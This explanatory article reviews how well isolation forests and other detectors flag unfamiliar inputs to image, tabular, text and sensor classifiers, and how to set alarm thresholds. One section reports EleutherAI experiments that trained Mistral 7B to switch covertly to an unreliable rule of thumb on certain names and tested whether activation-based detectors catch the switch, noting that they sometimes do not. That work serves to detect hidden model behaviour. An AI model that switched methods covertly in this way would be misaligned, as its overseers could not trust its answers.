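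To see what evidence a given k removes, the developer needs unfamiliar inputs, such as cases of a diagnosis left out of the training data, because familiar data cannot show this. The classifier must not have trained on that diagnosis either, because training tends to give every known class its own region of the feature space. The developer can then compare the catch rates for several values of k, for all the components and for the original features, using several random seeds. Repeating this with different diagnoses left out shows whether one k works for several kinds of unfamiliar input. The final test needs unfamiliar inputs that played no part in choosing k, because picking the best of many settings makes that setting look better than it is.

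## How many unfamiliar images has it caught in tests with image classifiers?

In a 2020 study of a skin-lesion classifier, isolation forests caught about 20% of the images showing a diagnosis the classifier had never seen, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. In a 2022 test on ordinary photographs, an isolation forest caught 44% of unfamiliar images on average, but the rate ranged from 6% to 97% depending on the classifier. Stronger detectors have appeared since, and several large recent comparisons don't include isolation forests.

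### One forest per diagnosis

Li and colleagues used the training images from the 2019 skin contest. In each of eight experiments, they removed one of the eight diagnoses and trained a ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, on the other seven. They held back 10% of the familiar images for testing. The filter had a forest of 200 trees for each of the seven known diagnoses. All eight tests are near OOD, because the images of the removed diagnosis also show skin lesions and come from the same collection.

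Retraining the network each time kept the removed diagnosis out of its training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) warns that without this precaution, a test score may reflect contamination instead of the detector's quality.

Li and colleagues compared their forests with Mahalanobis distance and with a network trained to output its own confidence:

| Removed diagnosis | AUROC, forests | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, learned confidence | Catch rate, forests | Catch rate, learned confidence |
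| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma | 0.692 | 0.611 | 0.625 | 20% | 2% |
| Mole | 0.631 | 0.554 | 0.438 | 9% | 0.4% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.754 | 0.570 | 0.824 | 27% | 30% |
| Actinic keratosis | 0.694 | 0.551 | 0.791 | 17% | 19% |
| Benign keratosis | 0.699 | 0.613 | 0.738 | 17% | 10% |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.746 | 0.544 | 0.697 | 27% | 9% |
| Vascular lesion | 0.748 | 0.599 | 0.481 | 16% | 1% |
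| Squamous cell carcinoma | 0.761 | 0.576 | 0.832 | 26% | 27% |
| Mean | 0.714 | 0.577 | 0.678 | 20% | 12% |

Of the methods tested, a variational autoencoder did worst, with a mean AUROC of 0.532. This network learns to compress and rebuild images, and should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

The forests beat Mahalanobis distance on all eight diagnoses. Learned confidence had a higher AUROC than the forests on four of them but was less dependable. On moles and vascular lesions its AUROC was below 0.5, so the network tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar images than the familiar ones. The forests' AUROC stayed between 0.63 and 0.76.

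The catch rates are still low for clinical use. When melanoma was the unfamiliar diagnosis, the filter let through about 80% of melanomas, and the classifier gave each of them one of seven other labels.

Some of the isolation forest's lead over Mahalanobis distance may reflect a weak version of that method, since Li and colleagues calculated the distance from only one layer. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) later showed on ImageNet classifiers that rescaling the feature vectors often improves the method a lot. So the skin results don't settle whether Mahalanobis distance did worse because it assumes bell-shaped clouds, as Li and colleagues concluded, or because of how they calculated it.

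Li and colleagues also fitted the forests to earlier layers of the network. AUROC averaged over the eight diagnoses was 0.58 one layer before the last, 0.55 two layers before and 0.53 three layers before. Moles were the exception. The forest fitted to the earliest of the four layers had an AUROC of 0.663 for moles and caught 19% of them, twice as many as the forest fitted to the last layer. Perhaps moles differ from the other lesions mainly in simple properties such as colour, which early layers record more directly.

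One set of these layer results is probably a copying error, because the figures for one layer on actinic keratosis are identical, in all four measures, to those for a different layer on benign keratosis. The gap between the last layer and the others is too wide for one wrong entry to change how they compare.

### A forest on the output probabilities

Diers and Pigorsch took EfficientNets, convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet, and trained them further on five image collections. They fitted a forest with scikit-learn's default settings to each classifier's output probabilities on validation images. They then tested each classifier with six other collections as OOD inputs.

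The table gives averages over the six. "Boosting" is a detector that Diers and Pigorsch trained on examples of unfamiliar images.

| Classifier | Classes | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, forest | AUROC, boosting | Catch rate, softmax | Catch rate, forest | Catch rate, boosting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 98% | 97% | 93% |
| Cassava leaves | 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 31% | 23% | 60% |
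| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 63% | 70% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 50% | 6% | 57% |
| Cars196 | 196 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 4% | 25% | 96% |
| Mean | | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 49% | 44% | 75% |

On average, the forest matched maximum softmax probability on AUROC but caught slightly fewer unfamiliar images. It missed 94% of the images from CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, while flagging images at random would have missed 95%.

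The CIFAR-10 result overstates the forest's advantage over softmax because two of the six collections treated as OOD, one of cars and one of cats and dogs, show classes the classifier was trained to recognize. The forest was much better than softmax at flagging the cars (AUROC 0.94 against 0.70) but worse at flagging the cats and dogs (0.75 against 0.83). Without these two collections, the mean AUROC is 0.963 for the forest and 0.952 for softmax, so the forest's lead shrinks from about 0.035 to 0.011.

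Zhang and colleagues handled such overlaps more carefully in OpenOOD v1.5. For the CIFAR tests, they removed 1,203 images from one OOD collection and 1,305 from another because those images showed known classes.

The averages also mix near and far OOD images, which Zhang and colleagues' division separates for the two CIFAR classifiers. Each entry gives the AUROC, with the catch rate in brackets.

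| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Forest | Boosting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Near: CIFAR-100 | 0.888 (69%) | 0.920 (68%) | 0.913 (53%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Far: house numbers | 0.940 (87%) | 0.948 (81%) | 0.964 (80%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Far: textures | 0.992 (98%) | 0.994 (98%) | 0.997 (99%) |
| CIFAR-100 | Near: CIFAR-10 | 0.839 (37%) | 0.635 (6%) | 0.696 (5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | Far: house numbers | 0.708 (31%) | 0.696 (3%) | 0.718 (20%) |
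| CIFAR-100 | Far: textures | 0.912 (59%) | 0.768 (12%) | 0.955 (82%) |

On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the forest had a slightly higher AUROC than softmax on all three collections, but its catch rate was never clearly higher. On CIFAR-100, it failed on far OOD images as well as near ones.

### Why did it fail on CIFAR-100?

The number of features is one possible cause, but it can't be the whole explanation. The CIFAR-100 classifier outputs 100 probabilities, and each path tests at most eight of them. But the forest beat softmax with the Cars196 classifier, which outputs 196.

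The number of familiar images per class may matter more. A subsample of 256 contains about 26 images of each CIFAR-10 class but only two or three of each CIFAR-100 class. If the classifier confidently recognises a trout, the image has a high value on the trout output that hardly any other image in the subsample shares, so one split on that output can nearly isolate it. An unfamiliar image whose probability is spread thinly over many classes has a low value on every output, so it stays with the majority at most splits. The forest would then give some familiar, confidently classified images higher anomaly scores than unfamiliar images with very uncertain predictions.

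This would fit the odd combination of an AUROC of 0.71 and a catch rate of 6%. Unfamiliar images scored higher than familiar ones overall, but familiar images got the very highest scores about as often as unfamiliar ones did. Diers and Pigorsch did not test this explanation.

Cars196 is different because the classifier was often unsure about familiar images too. It got 34% of them wrong, compared with 15% for CIFAR-100. To accept 95% of familiar cars, a softmax filter had to accept any image whose top class got at least 7.7% of the probability, and nearly every unfamiliar image passed. The forest could also use how the rest of the probability was distributed. For a familiar car, the classifier probably divides the probability among similar car models, while for a picture of a leaf it may divide it in a more unusual pattern.

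### What a detector gains from examples of unfamiliar images

Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Diers and Pigorsch trained such a model to distinguish the classifier's outputs on familiar images from its outputs on food pictures. Unlike an isolation forest, gradient boosting can choose the splits that best separate the two groups. Its AUROC of 0.99 on Cars196 shows that the outputs contained nearly all the information needed to recognise unfamiliar images, but the forest's random splits made poor use of it.

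This approach assumes that future unfamiliar images will produce outputs like those for food. Diers and Pigorsch support the assumption with a two-dimensional map of the CIFAR-10 classifier's outputs, in which familiar images formed a cluster for each class. Food pictures and house numbers both fell between the clusters, where a forest can give them ordinary scores.

The assumption is weaker for near OOD, where the unfamiliar images resemble the training images. When the CIFAR-100 classifier was given CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar inputs, boosting had an AUROC of 0.70, well below softmax's 0.84, and its catch rate was no better than that of random flagging. A classifier's output for a frog may be much closer to its output for a lizard than to its output for a plate of food.

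How the examples are used also matters. Diers and Pigorsch tested outlier exposure, which trains the classifier itself to spread its probability evenly over all classes when given a food picture. This raised the mean AUROC only from 0.85 to 0.86.

A test of detectors trained on examples of unfamiliar images is fair only if those examples differ from the unfamiliar images in the test. Zhang and colleagues require that the two sets have no classes in common. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule, which they say turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

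*OpenMIBOOD*, a more recent study, compares 24 detectors on medical images, including tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. The best detector combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network and uses OOD examples to weight them. Its mean AUROC on near OOD was 0.961, compared with 0.807 for the next best. But the OOD examples came from a separate part of the same near-OOD collections as the test images. The detector also did much worse on slides that came from the same scanner and hospital as the training data and differed mainly in the type of cancer, so much of its success came from detecting changes of equipment. Li and colleagues' forests had no OOD examples and had to detect a new diagnosis within one collection, which is a harder task.

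### Other detectors on the same hidden features

Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, compared an isolation forest with other detectors on the same networks. They trained a ResNet-50 and a Swin Transformer, a newer type of image network, on each of five image collections. They fitted a forest to the last hidden features (2,048 in the ResNet and 1,024 in the Swin). The nearest-neighbour detector in the table uses the ten closest training images.

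| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Network | Forest | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near: CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Swin | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Near: CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 0.639 | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.939 |
| Near: CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Swin | 0.591 | 0.947 | 0.913 | 0.957 |
| Near: CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.612 | 0.786 | 0.699 | 0.804 |
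| Far: digits / clothing | Swin | 0.985 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Far: digits / clothing | ResNet | 0.672 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Far: clothing / digits | Swin | 0.973 | 0.914 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Far: clothing / digits | ResNet | 0.890 | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.945 |

The tests covered 12 combinations of network and image collections, four of them with Roman numerals. The forest had the lowest AUROC in ten. It beat softmax only when the classifier had been trained on clothing and the unfamiliar images were digits.

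The problem is clearest with the digit classifier. Mahalanobis distance on the ResNet's features separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, so the features contained enough information to tell them apart, but the forest scored only 0.672. A low score would be expected if the forest's splits rarely combined the right features, though Kuan and Mueller did not look for the cause.

Kuan and Mueller's results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose forests easily beat Mahalanobis distance. But the two studies used different images, and Li and colleagues used a forest for each class, while Kuan and Mueller used a single forest for all the classes. Kuan and Mueller's Mahalanobis detector also used the class labels, which their forest ignored. Separate forests might have narrowed the gap between the two methods, especially with 100 classes.

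Kuan and Mueller took the idea of a forest on hidden features from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, by Luan, Gu and colleagues. That study compared a forest with the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Luan and colleagues also preferred the alternative to the forest, citing its accuracy and its speed during testing.

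Recent tests of isolation forests on deep features are scarce. *MOOD* (2026) includes one, but its networks predict the properties of materials rather than classify images. The forest's mean AUROC was 0.502, about the same as guessing. The best detector reached only 0.531, and even a linear model trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs would have reached about 0.54, so there was little difference for any detector to find.

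### Which detectors lead now?

The four recent comparisons in this table list their detectors, and none of them includes an isolation forest:

| Comparison | Detectors or baselines | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *OpenMIBOOD* | 24 | Medical |
| Krumpl and colleagues | 21 | ImageNet |
| Rozumnyi and colleagues | 21 | ImageNet |
| *MahaVar* | 16 | ImageNet and CIFAR |

Distances in feature space do well in several of these studies. *Mahalanobis++* tested Mahalanobis distance on rescaled features with 44 ImageNet networks and found that it consistently beat nearest neighbours. *MahaVar* (2026) adds a term for how much an image's distances to different classes vary. Averaged over three networks, this method gave the best results on every near-OOD collection and on two of the three far-OOD collections. Plain Mahalanobis distance did worse than nearest neighbours on both near and far OOD in *COMBOOD*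 (2026).

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, and no detector was best on all of them. Detection improved as classifier accuracy approached the standard version's 76%, then declined slightly among the more accurate classifiers. They found that some modern training methods, such as blending pairs of training images, bring the features closer together, so that familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. A forest's catch rate on one network may therefore be a poor guide to its rate on another, even if both classify equally well.

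Near OOD remains difficult for the leading detectors too. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) collects the best AUROCs that OpenOOD v1.5 found for detectors added to a finished classifier:

| Classifier's training data | Best near-OOD AUROC | Best far-OOD AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.811 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.837 | 0.939 |
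| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.782 | 0.957 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the forest's AUROC of 0.92 on CIFAR-10, because Diers and Pigorsch used a different network that was pretrained on ImageNet.

Newer networks have improved results on older test collections, but results are worse on a harder collection. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) gathers 655 images that ImageNet's makers had mistakenly placed in one of its 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. With the EVA02-L network, the best detector for each collection caught 99% of the plant photographs, 79% of the textures, 83% of the images in an established near-OOD collection and 35% of the mislabelled images. The AUROC on the mislabelled images was still 0.842.

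Rozumnyi and colleagues caught more unfamiliar images with vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names. They had a language model suggest 20 closely related classes for each known class, then flagged images that matched the suggested names better than the known ones. The best catch rate rose from 28% to 49%, and it reached 94% when they supplied the true names of the unfamiliar classes. As with the food pictures, the result depended on how well the developer could anticipate the unfamiliar classes.

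Image researchers still use the idea of isolation. *DIsoN* (2025) applies it to medical images by training a network to separate each new image from the training images. If the network can do this easily, the image counts as unfamiliar. This method replaces the forest's random cuts with learned ones, but it needs a new round of training for every image it checks.

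## How well does it do on tables, text and language-model features?

The isolation forest is among the best general-purpose detectors on tables. It had the highest mean AUROC, 0.756, in a 2026 comparison of ten standard detectors on 34 benchmark tables. But those tests measure how well a detector finds rare labelled anomalies, which is a different task from recognising inputs that a classifier never learned about. Its results on language-model features range from almost perfect to no better than guessing, depending on the task.

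### Benchmark tables

*ADBench* (2022) compares 30 detection algorithms on 57 datasets. Of the datasets, 47 are ordinary tables, such as medical measurements and network records, and the other 10 are larger datasets adapted from images and text.

Szalai and Horváth note that no method in the original study consistently beat the rest. They reran ten standard detectors on the 47 tables, with ten random seeds each. They used only the faster detectors on tables with more than 20,000 records or 500 features.

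| Detector | What it measures | Mean AUROC, 34 smaller tables | Mean AUROC, all 47 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation forest | path length | 0.756 | 0.763 |
| Nearest neighbours | distance to nearby points | 0.748 | not run |
| CBLOF | distance to large clusters | 0.746 | 0.751 |
| One-class support vector machine | position relative to a learned boundary | 0.734 | not run |
| COPOD | extremeness in each feature | 0.732 | 0.747 |
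| HBOS | rarity in each feature's histogram | 0.730 | 0.739 |
| PCA | distance from the main components | 0.721 | not run |
| ECOD | extremeness in each feature | 0.721 | 0.742 |
| LODA | rarity in random projections | 0.685 | 0.662 |
| Local outlier factor | density compared with neighbours | 0.648 | not run |

The forest's lead is small, and the nearest-neighbour detector had a higher AUROC on more than half of the 34 smaller tables. On a table of spoken vowels, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.969 and the forest 0.755. On one table of handwritten digits, the forest scored 0.722 and the nearest-neighbour detector 0.419. Choosing either detector without testing it is therefore risky.

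The forest's results also varied widely around the average. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 on six tables and below 0.5 on another six. On a table of yeast proteins it was 0.397, so the forest tended to score the labelled anomalies as more normal than the other records.

HBOS scores each feature separately, yet its mean AUROC was only 0.026 below the forest's. This suggests that many of the anomalies in these tables are extreme in individual features, which makes them relatively easy for a forest to find. Fewer are probably like the patient with a child's height and an adult's blood pressure, whose values are unusual only in combination.

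Sloping cuts may help an isolation forest on tables. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*, by Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, compared 33 algorithms on 52 tables. The Extended Isolation Forest, which uses sloping cuts, significantly outperformed most of the others.

### Rare records and unfamiliar ones

The labelled anomalies in a benchmark may closely resemble a classifier's training data. One *ADBench* table contains card payments, with the fraudulent ones labelled as anomalies, and the forest's AUROC on it was 0.950. But fraud is one of a fraud classifier's two classes, and the classifier has trained on many examples of it. A filter that flagged every fraudulent payment would withhold the classifier's answers on the payments it is meant to detect.

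The benchmark also trains the forest on data that includes the anomalies, whereas a filter's trees are already fixed when unfamiliar inputs arrive.

Sternby et al. and Aryal et al. came closer to screening by keeping anomalies out of the training data. But neither study used the forest to filter a classifier's inputs, so the results do not show how often a classifier would have misclassified the flagged records.

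How well an isolation forest screens patient records should depend mainly on how many measurements change. Suppose a classifier was trained on adults' records with 20 measurements each, and someone enters a newborn's record. If ten of the measurements are plainly abnormal for an adult, a path of eight splits has a 99.6% chance of testing at least one of them. If the new patient is instead an adult with an unfamiliar disease that alters two blood values, the chance is 57%, and the altered values may still fall within the training range.

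The newborn is far OOD and the unfamiliar disease is near OOD. A single AUROC for "unfamiliar patients" would mix the two, as the averages over image collections did. Detecting the unfamiliar disease is probably the more important test for a hospital, since staff would recognize a newborn without any filter.

### Text

An isolation forest needs numerical input, so the developer first has to turn each text into a feature vector, and the forest can detect only differences that the vector preserves. A simple method is to give every word a vector, with similar vectors for words of similar meaning, and add them up. Manolache (2021) points out in *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* that the sum discards word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" then have identical features, so any isolation forest gives them the same score.

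Language models produce vectors that depend on context and word order, so a forest that uses them can account for both. These vectors also give the forest hundreds or thousands of features to split on.

Manolache treats the isolation forest and the one-class support vector machine as two classical methods for detecting anomalies in text, and develops a learned detector called DATE. Training hides or replaces some words in normal texts, and the network learns to recognise which words are replacements and which of several masking patterns produced the text. DATE calculates a new text's anomaly score from the probabilities the network assigns to its individual words.

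DATE beat the previous best AUROC by 4.7 percentage points on 20Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, and by 6.9 points on AG News, a collection of news stories. It still beat the other methods when 10% of its training texts were anomalies and theirs contained none. DATE probably does better because it learns what normal wording looks like, whereas an isolation forest can only use the features it is given.

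### Sensor data passed through a language model

Hermary and colleagues used isolation forests to test whether language models produce useful features for data that isn't language. Their four datasets contain readings from computer servers, a pumping system, a water-treatment plant and a water-distribution network. The method has five steps:

1. Cut the readings into windows of between 4 and 128 time steps.
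2. Stretch the measurements at each time step, by interpolation, to the length of the vector that the language model uses for one token.
3. Pass the window through the model and join its outputs into a single vector. With GPT-2 and 128 time steps, this vector has 98,304 numbers.
4. Reduce it to 512 numbers with PCA, which kept about 98% of the variance on average.
5. Fit a forest of 100 trees and score each window.

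A window counts as anomalous if any time step in it is anomalous. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four datasets and all window sizes. For the right-hand column, the researchers replaced all the model's learned weights with random ones.

| Language model | Pre-trained | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.572 | 0.601 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.594 | 0.601 |
| Phi-3 | 0.564 | 0.597 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.615 | 0.600 |

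An isolation forest on the raw readings had a mean AUROC of 0.376. Every language model improved on this, but what the models had learned from text made little difference. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 did 7 to 8 percentage points worse than the small one in most of the tests.

The random models did better than a random linear projection and a small, simpler random network. Hermary and colleagues conclude that the architecture of language models, rather than their training on language, helps separate the anomalies.

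The researchers fitted these forests on the test data, anomalies included, so the forests were not deployed filters. In the server data, 28% of the time steps were anomalous, so the anomalies were not rare. In the pumping data, an anomalous episode lasted about 2,400 time steps on average. Windows from such an episode may closely resemble one another, which would make them harder to isolate.

Masking could explain why the raw readings scored below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.376 means the forest usually ranked anomalous windows as more normal than ordinary ones. Reversing its scores would give 0.624, slightly more than any language model achieved. The raw readings therefore contained information about the anomalies, although a developer could not know in advance that the scores needed reversing.

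PCA probably accounts for part of the improvement too. It can only reduce a vector to 512 numbers if the vector is longer than that, and short windows of raw readings are not. On three of the four datasets, the raw result jumped at exactly the window size where the vector first exceeded 512 numbers:

| Dataset | Longest window with up to 512 numbers | AUROC | Next window size | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
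| Servers | 16 steps, 400 numbers | 0.255 | 32 steps, 800 numbers | 0.455 |
| Pumping system | 8 steps, 352 numbers | 0.159 | 16 steps, 704 numbers | 0.608 |
| Water treatment | 8 steps, 408 numbers | 0.139 | 16 steps, 816 numbers | 0.638 |
| Water distribution | 4 steps, 492 numbers | 0.245 | 8 steps, 984 numbers | 0.260 |

Longer windows also contain more information, but that alone would not explain why results on the server data jumped one window size later than those on the pumping and water-treatment data. The language-model vectors had more than 512 numbers at every window size, so they always benefited from PCA.

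The comparison is fairer with windows of 32 steps, because the raw vectors are then long enough on all four datasets. At that length, GPT-2's features averaged 0.582 and the raw readings 0.486. This gap of about 0.10 is half the gap between the overall averages. PCA seems to have helped here, though it can also discard the evidence of an anomaly.

AnomalyTransformer, a detector that the researchers trained on each dataset's normal data, did better than any of these forests. Its AUROC was about 0.80 on three datasets and 0.53 on the fourth, which came from a water-distribution network. The forest that used features from the small Qwen2, the best of the language models, averaged between 0.64 and 0.72 on the first three and 0.44 on the fourth.

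### Detecting when a language model switches methods

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran a test closer to screening. The researchers fitted isolation forests on trusted examples only, then used them to score new examples. The features were a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a question.

They first trained Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a question mentioned one of a set of "Alice-like" names, and to follow a rule of thumb that was only sometimes right when it mentioned a "Bob-like" name. The detector was meant to flag when the model was following the rule of thumb.

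The detectors were trained on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested on hard questions with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. A detector therefore had to flag the change of method without flagging questions merely because they were harder or used new names. The language model had been trained on both Alice-like and Bob-like questions, so the Bob-like questions were new only to the detector.

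The researchers fitted a forest of 20 trees for each layer of the network. The table gives each detector's AUROC averaged over the layers, plus the forest's AUROC at layer 13, where it did best overall.

| Task | Forest | Mahalanobis | Local outlier factor | Forest, layer 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.796 | 0.900 | 0.855 | 0.996 |
| Subtraction | 0.872 | 0.908 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
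| Multiplication | 0.821 | 0.869 | 0.848 | 0.976 |
| Modular addition | 0.735 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.997 |
| City populations | 0.697 | 0.635 | 0.864 | 0.971 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.666 | 0.821 | 0.732 | 0.739 |
| Sentiment | 0.521 | 0.607 | 0.619 | 0.496 |
| Science questions | 0.437 | 0.477 | 0.547 | 0.487 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.504 | 0.546 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.739 | 0.749 | 0.798 |

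The forest did worse than the local outlier factor on all nine tasks and worse than Mahalanobis distance on eight. It had few trees, which made its scores noisier than usual, and more trees might have narrowed the gap.

Still, the forest was almost perfect on arithmetic at layer 13. A forest of 20 trees with the usual height limit applies at most 160 splits to an input, while each layer of Mistral 7B has thousands of activations, so the switch to Bob's method must have changed a large share of them. On addition problems, the forest detected the switch at that layer about equally well whether or not Bob's rule gave the right answer.

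The layer-13 results are optimistic because the researchers chose that layer using the test results. For the other two detectors, they could avoid choosing a layer by combining the scores from all layers, which gave mean AUROCs of 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.846 for the local outlier factor.

On the last three tasks in the table, the forest performed close to chance at every setting shown. The science questions had an additional problem, because the correct answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones. Nearly all the test questions therefore differed from the training questions in a way that had nothing to do with Bob. A detector that responds to anything unusual will give high scores to Alice's questions too.

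Changing the features helped on one of the difficult tasks. The researchers estimated how much the model's answer would change if they replaced the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words, with its average. They fitted a forest on these estimates instead of the activations. The forest's AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.880 on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, but fell to 0.377 on sentiment. Over the eight tasks with results for both detectors, the forest averaged 0.756 on these features and the local outlier factor averaged 0.829.

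### A second language model

The results from Mistral did not carry over well to another model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and found that no detector worked across all models and tasks. They tested Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor and several other scores, but report no results for an isolation forest, so their finding is not direct evidence about forests.

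The table gives the AUROC averaged over their detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, mean of five tasks | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Part of the drop occurred because Llama never properly learned to switch methods on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. But the detectors also did badly on the city-population and sentiment tasks, where Llama did learn to switch.

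A forest would probably have done poorly on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the tasks and layers hard for one detector were usually hard for the others. The correlation between the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor was 0.97, although the two measure quite different things.

In a follow-up report, EleutherAI traced much of the difference between the two language models to how far apart the two kinds of question lay in the activations. The researchers measured this separation as:

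S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance of the activations)

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activation vectors for the two kinds of question. When S is 0.01, the distance between the averages is a tenth of the overall spread (the square root of the total variance). Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and that few did badly when it was above 0.1.

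Llama's separation was smaller than Mistral's. Two more elaborate sets of features, from networks trained to re-describe Llama's activations, gave results close to what Mahalanobis distance gave on the activations. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority. A developer can't calculate S before deployment without examples of the anomalous behaviour.

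## How is the alarm threshold set, and what does an alarm say about the classifier's answer?

The operator usually sets the threshold by choosing what share of familiar inputs the filter may flag by mistake. This limits false alarms, but most alarms can still be false if unfamiliar inputs are rare. An alarm shows only that an input is unusual. The classifier may still be right about that input, and it can also make mistakes on ordinary inputs.

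### The contamination setting

In scikit-learn, the `contamination` setting specifies the share of the training data to treat as outliers. It suits an analyst who is cleaning a dataset and knows roughly how many records are bad. The software does not estimate this share, so a value of 0.01 flags 1% of the records whether the dataset contains no bad records or thousands.

A filter's training data should contain no outliers, so the accurate value for contamination would be zero, which scikit-learn doesn't accept. A contamination of 0.05 makes the filter flag about 5% of familiar inputs. It doesn't describe the share of future inputs that will be OOD, which the developer rarely knows.

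Even that is only approximate, because an extreme point scores higher if it was in the forest's training data, as the value of 1,000 did in the earlier example. A threshold based on training scores can therefore be too high, especially if the training set is so small that each point appears in many of the trees.

The developer sets the threshold using held-out data, which are familiar inputs that neither the classifier nor the forest has used. The forest scores these inputs, and the developer chooses the threshold that 5% of them exceed. This method doesn't require guessing how common out-of-distribution inputs will be.

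The choice of threshold can matter a lot. Diers and Pigorsch used scikit-learn's default threshold in their tests on photographs. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and pictures of cars as the OOD inputs, the filter wrongly accepted or rejected 33% of all the pictures. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures would have reduced this to 21%, judging by their figures.

### Why most alarms can be false

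Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. The filter accepts 95% of familiar inputs and catches 44% of OOD inputs, the average catch rate that Diers and Pigorsch found. It raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 familiar inputs, catches 44 OOD inputs and misses 56. Only 44 of the 539 alarms, or about 8%, are for OOD inputs.

The result depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are:

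| OOD inputs per 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | OOD share of unflagged inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 500 | 0.9% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 44 | 56 | 495 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 440 | 560 | 450 | 49% | 6% |
| 2,500 | 1,100 | 1,400 | 375 | 75% | 16% |

The last row resembles the 2019 skin contest, where about a quarter of the test images showed something unfamiliar. A filter that looks useful on a test set like that can raise mostly false alarms in a clinic where unfamiliar lesions are rare.

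The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that an input is in-distribution. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the chance that an input is OOD falls from 1% to 0.6% when the filter accepts it.

Even if the filter caught all 100 OOD inputs at the same threshold, only 17% of its alarms would be right. If it caught 44, it could flag at most 44 familiar inputs, or 0.44% of them, for half its alarms to be right. The operator could raise the threshold to reach that rate, but the filter would then catch fewer OOD inputs.

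### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns an anomaly score into a statement about false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study how to use these values for outlier detection. The method works with any detector, including an isolation forest:

1. Fit the forest on one part of the clean data.
2. Score the rest, called the calibration set, which has n inputs.
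3. Score the new input.
4. Count the calibration inputs that score at least as high as the new one.
5. Add 1 to the count and divide by n + 1. The result is the p-value.
6. Flag the input if its p-value is at most 5%, or whatever rate of false alarms the operator has chosen.

The 20 familiar images from the earlier example can serve as a calibration set. The OOD image at 0.70 scored higher than all of them, so its p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and the filter flags it. The OOD image at 0.58 scored lower than one familiar image, so its p-value is 2/21, or 0.095. The filter accepts it, along with the other two OOD images, whose p-values are 0.14 and 1.

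If a new input comes from the same source as the calibration set, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This assumes that the new input and the n calibration inputs are exchangeable, as independent draws from one unchanging source are. The new input is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and it triggers an alarm only if it lands in the top 5%.

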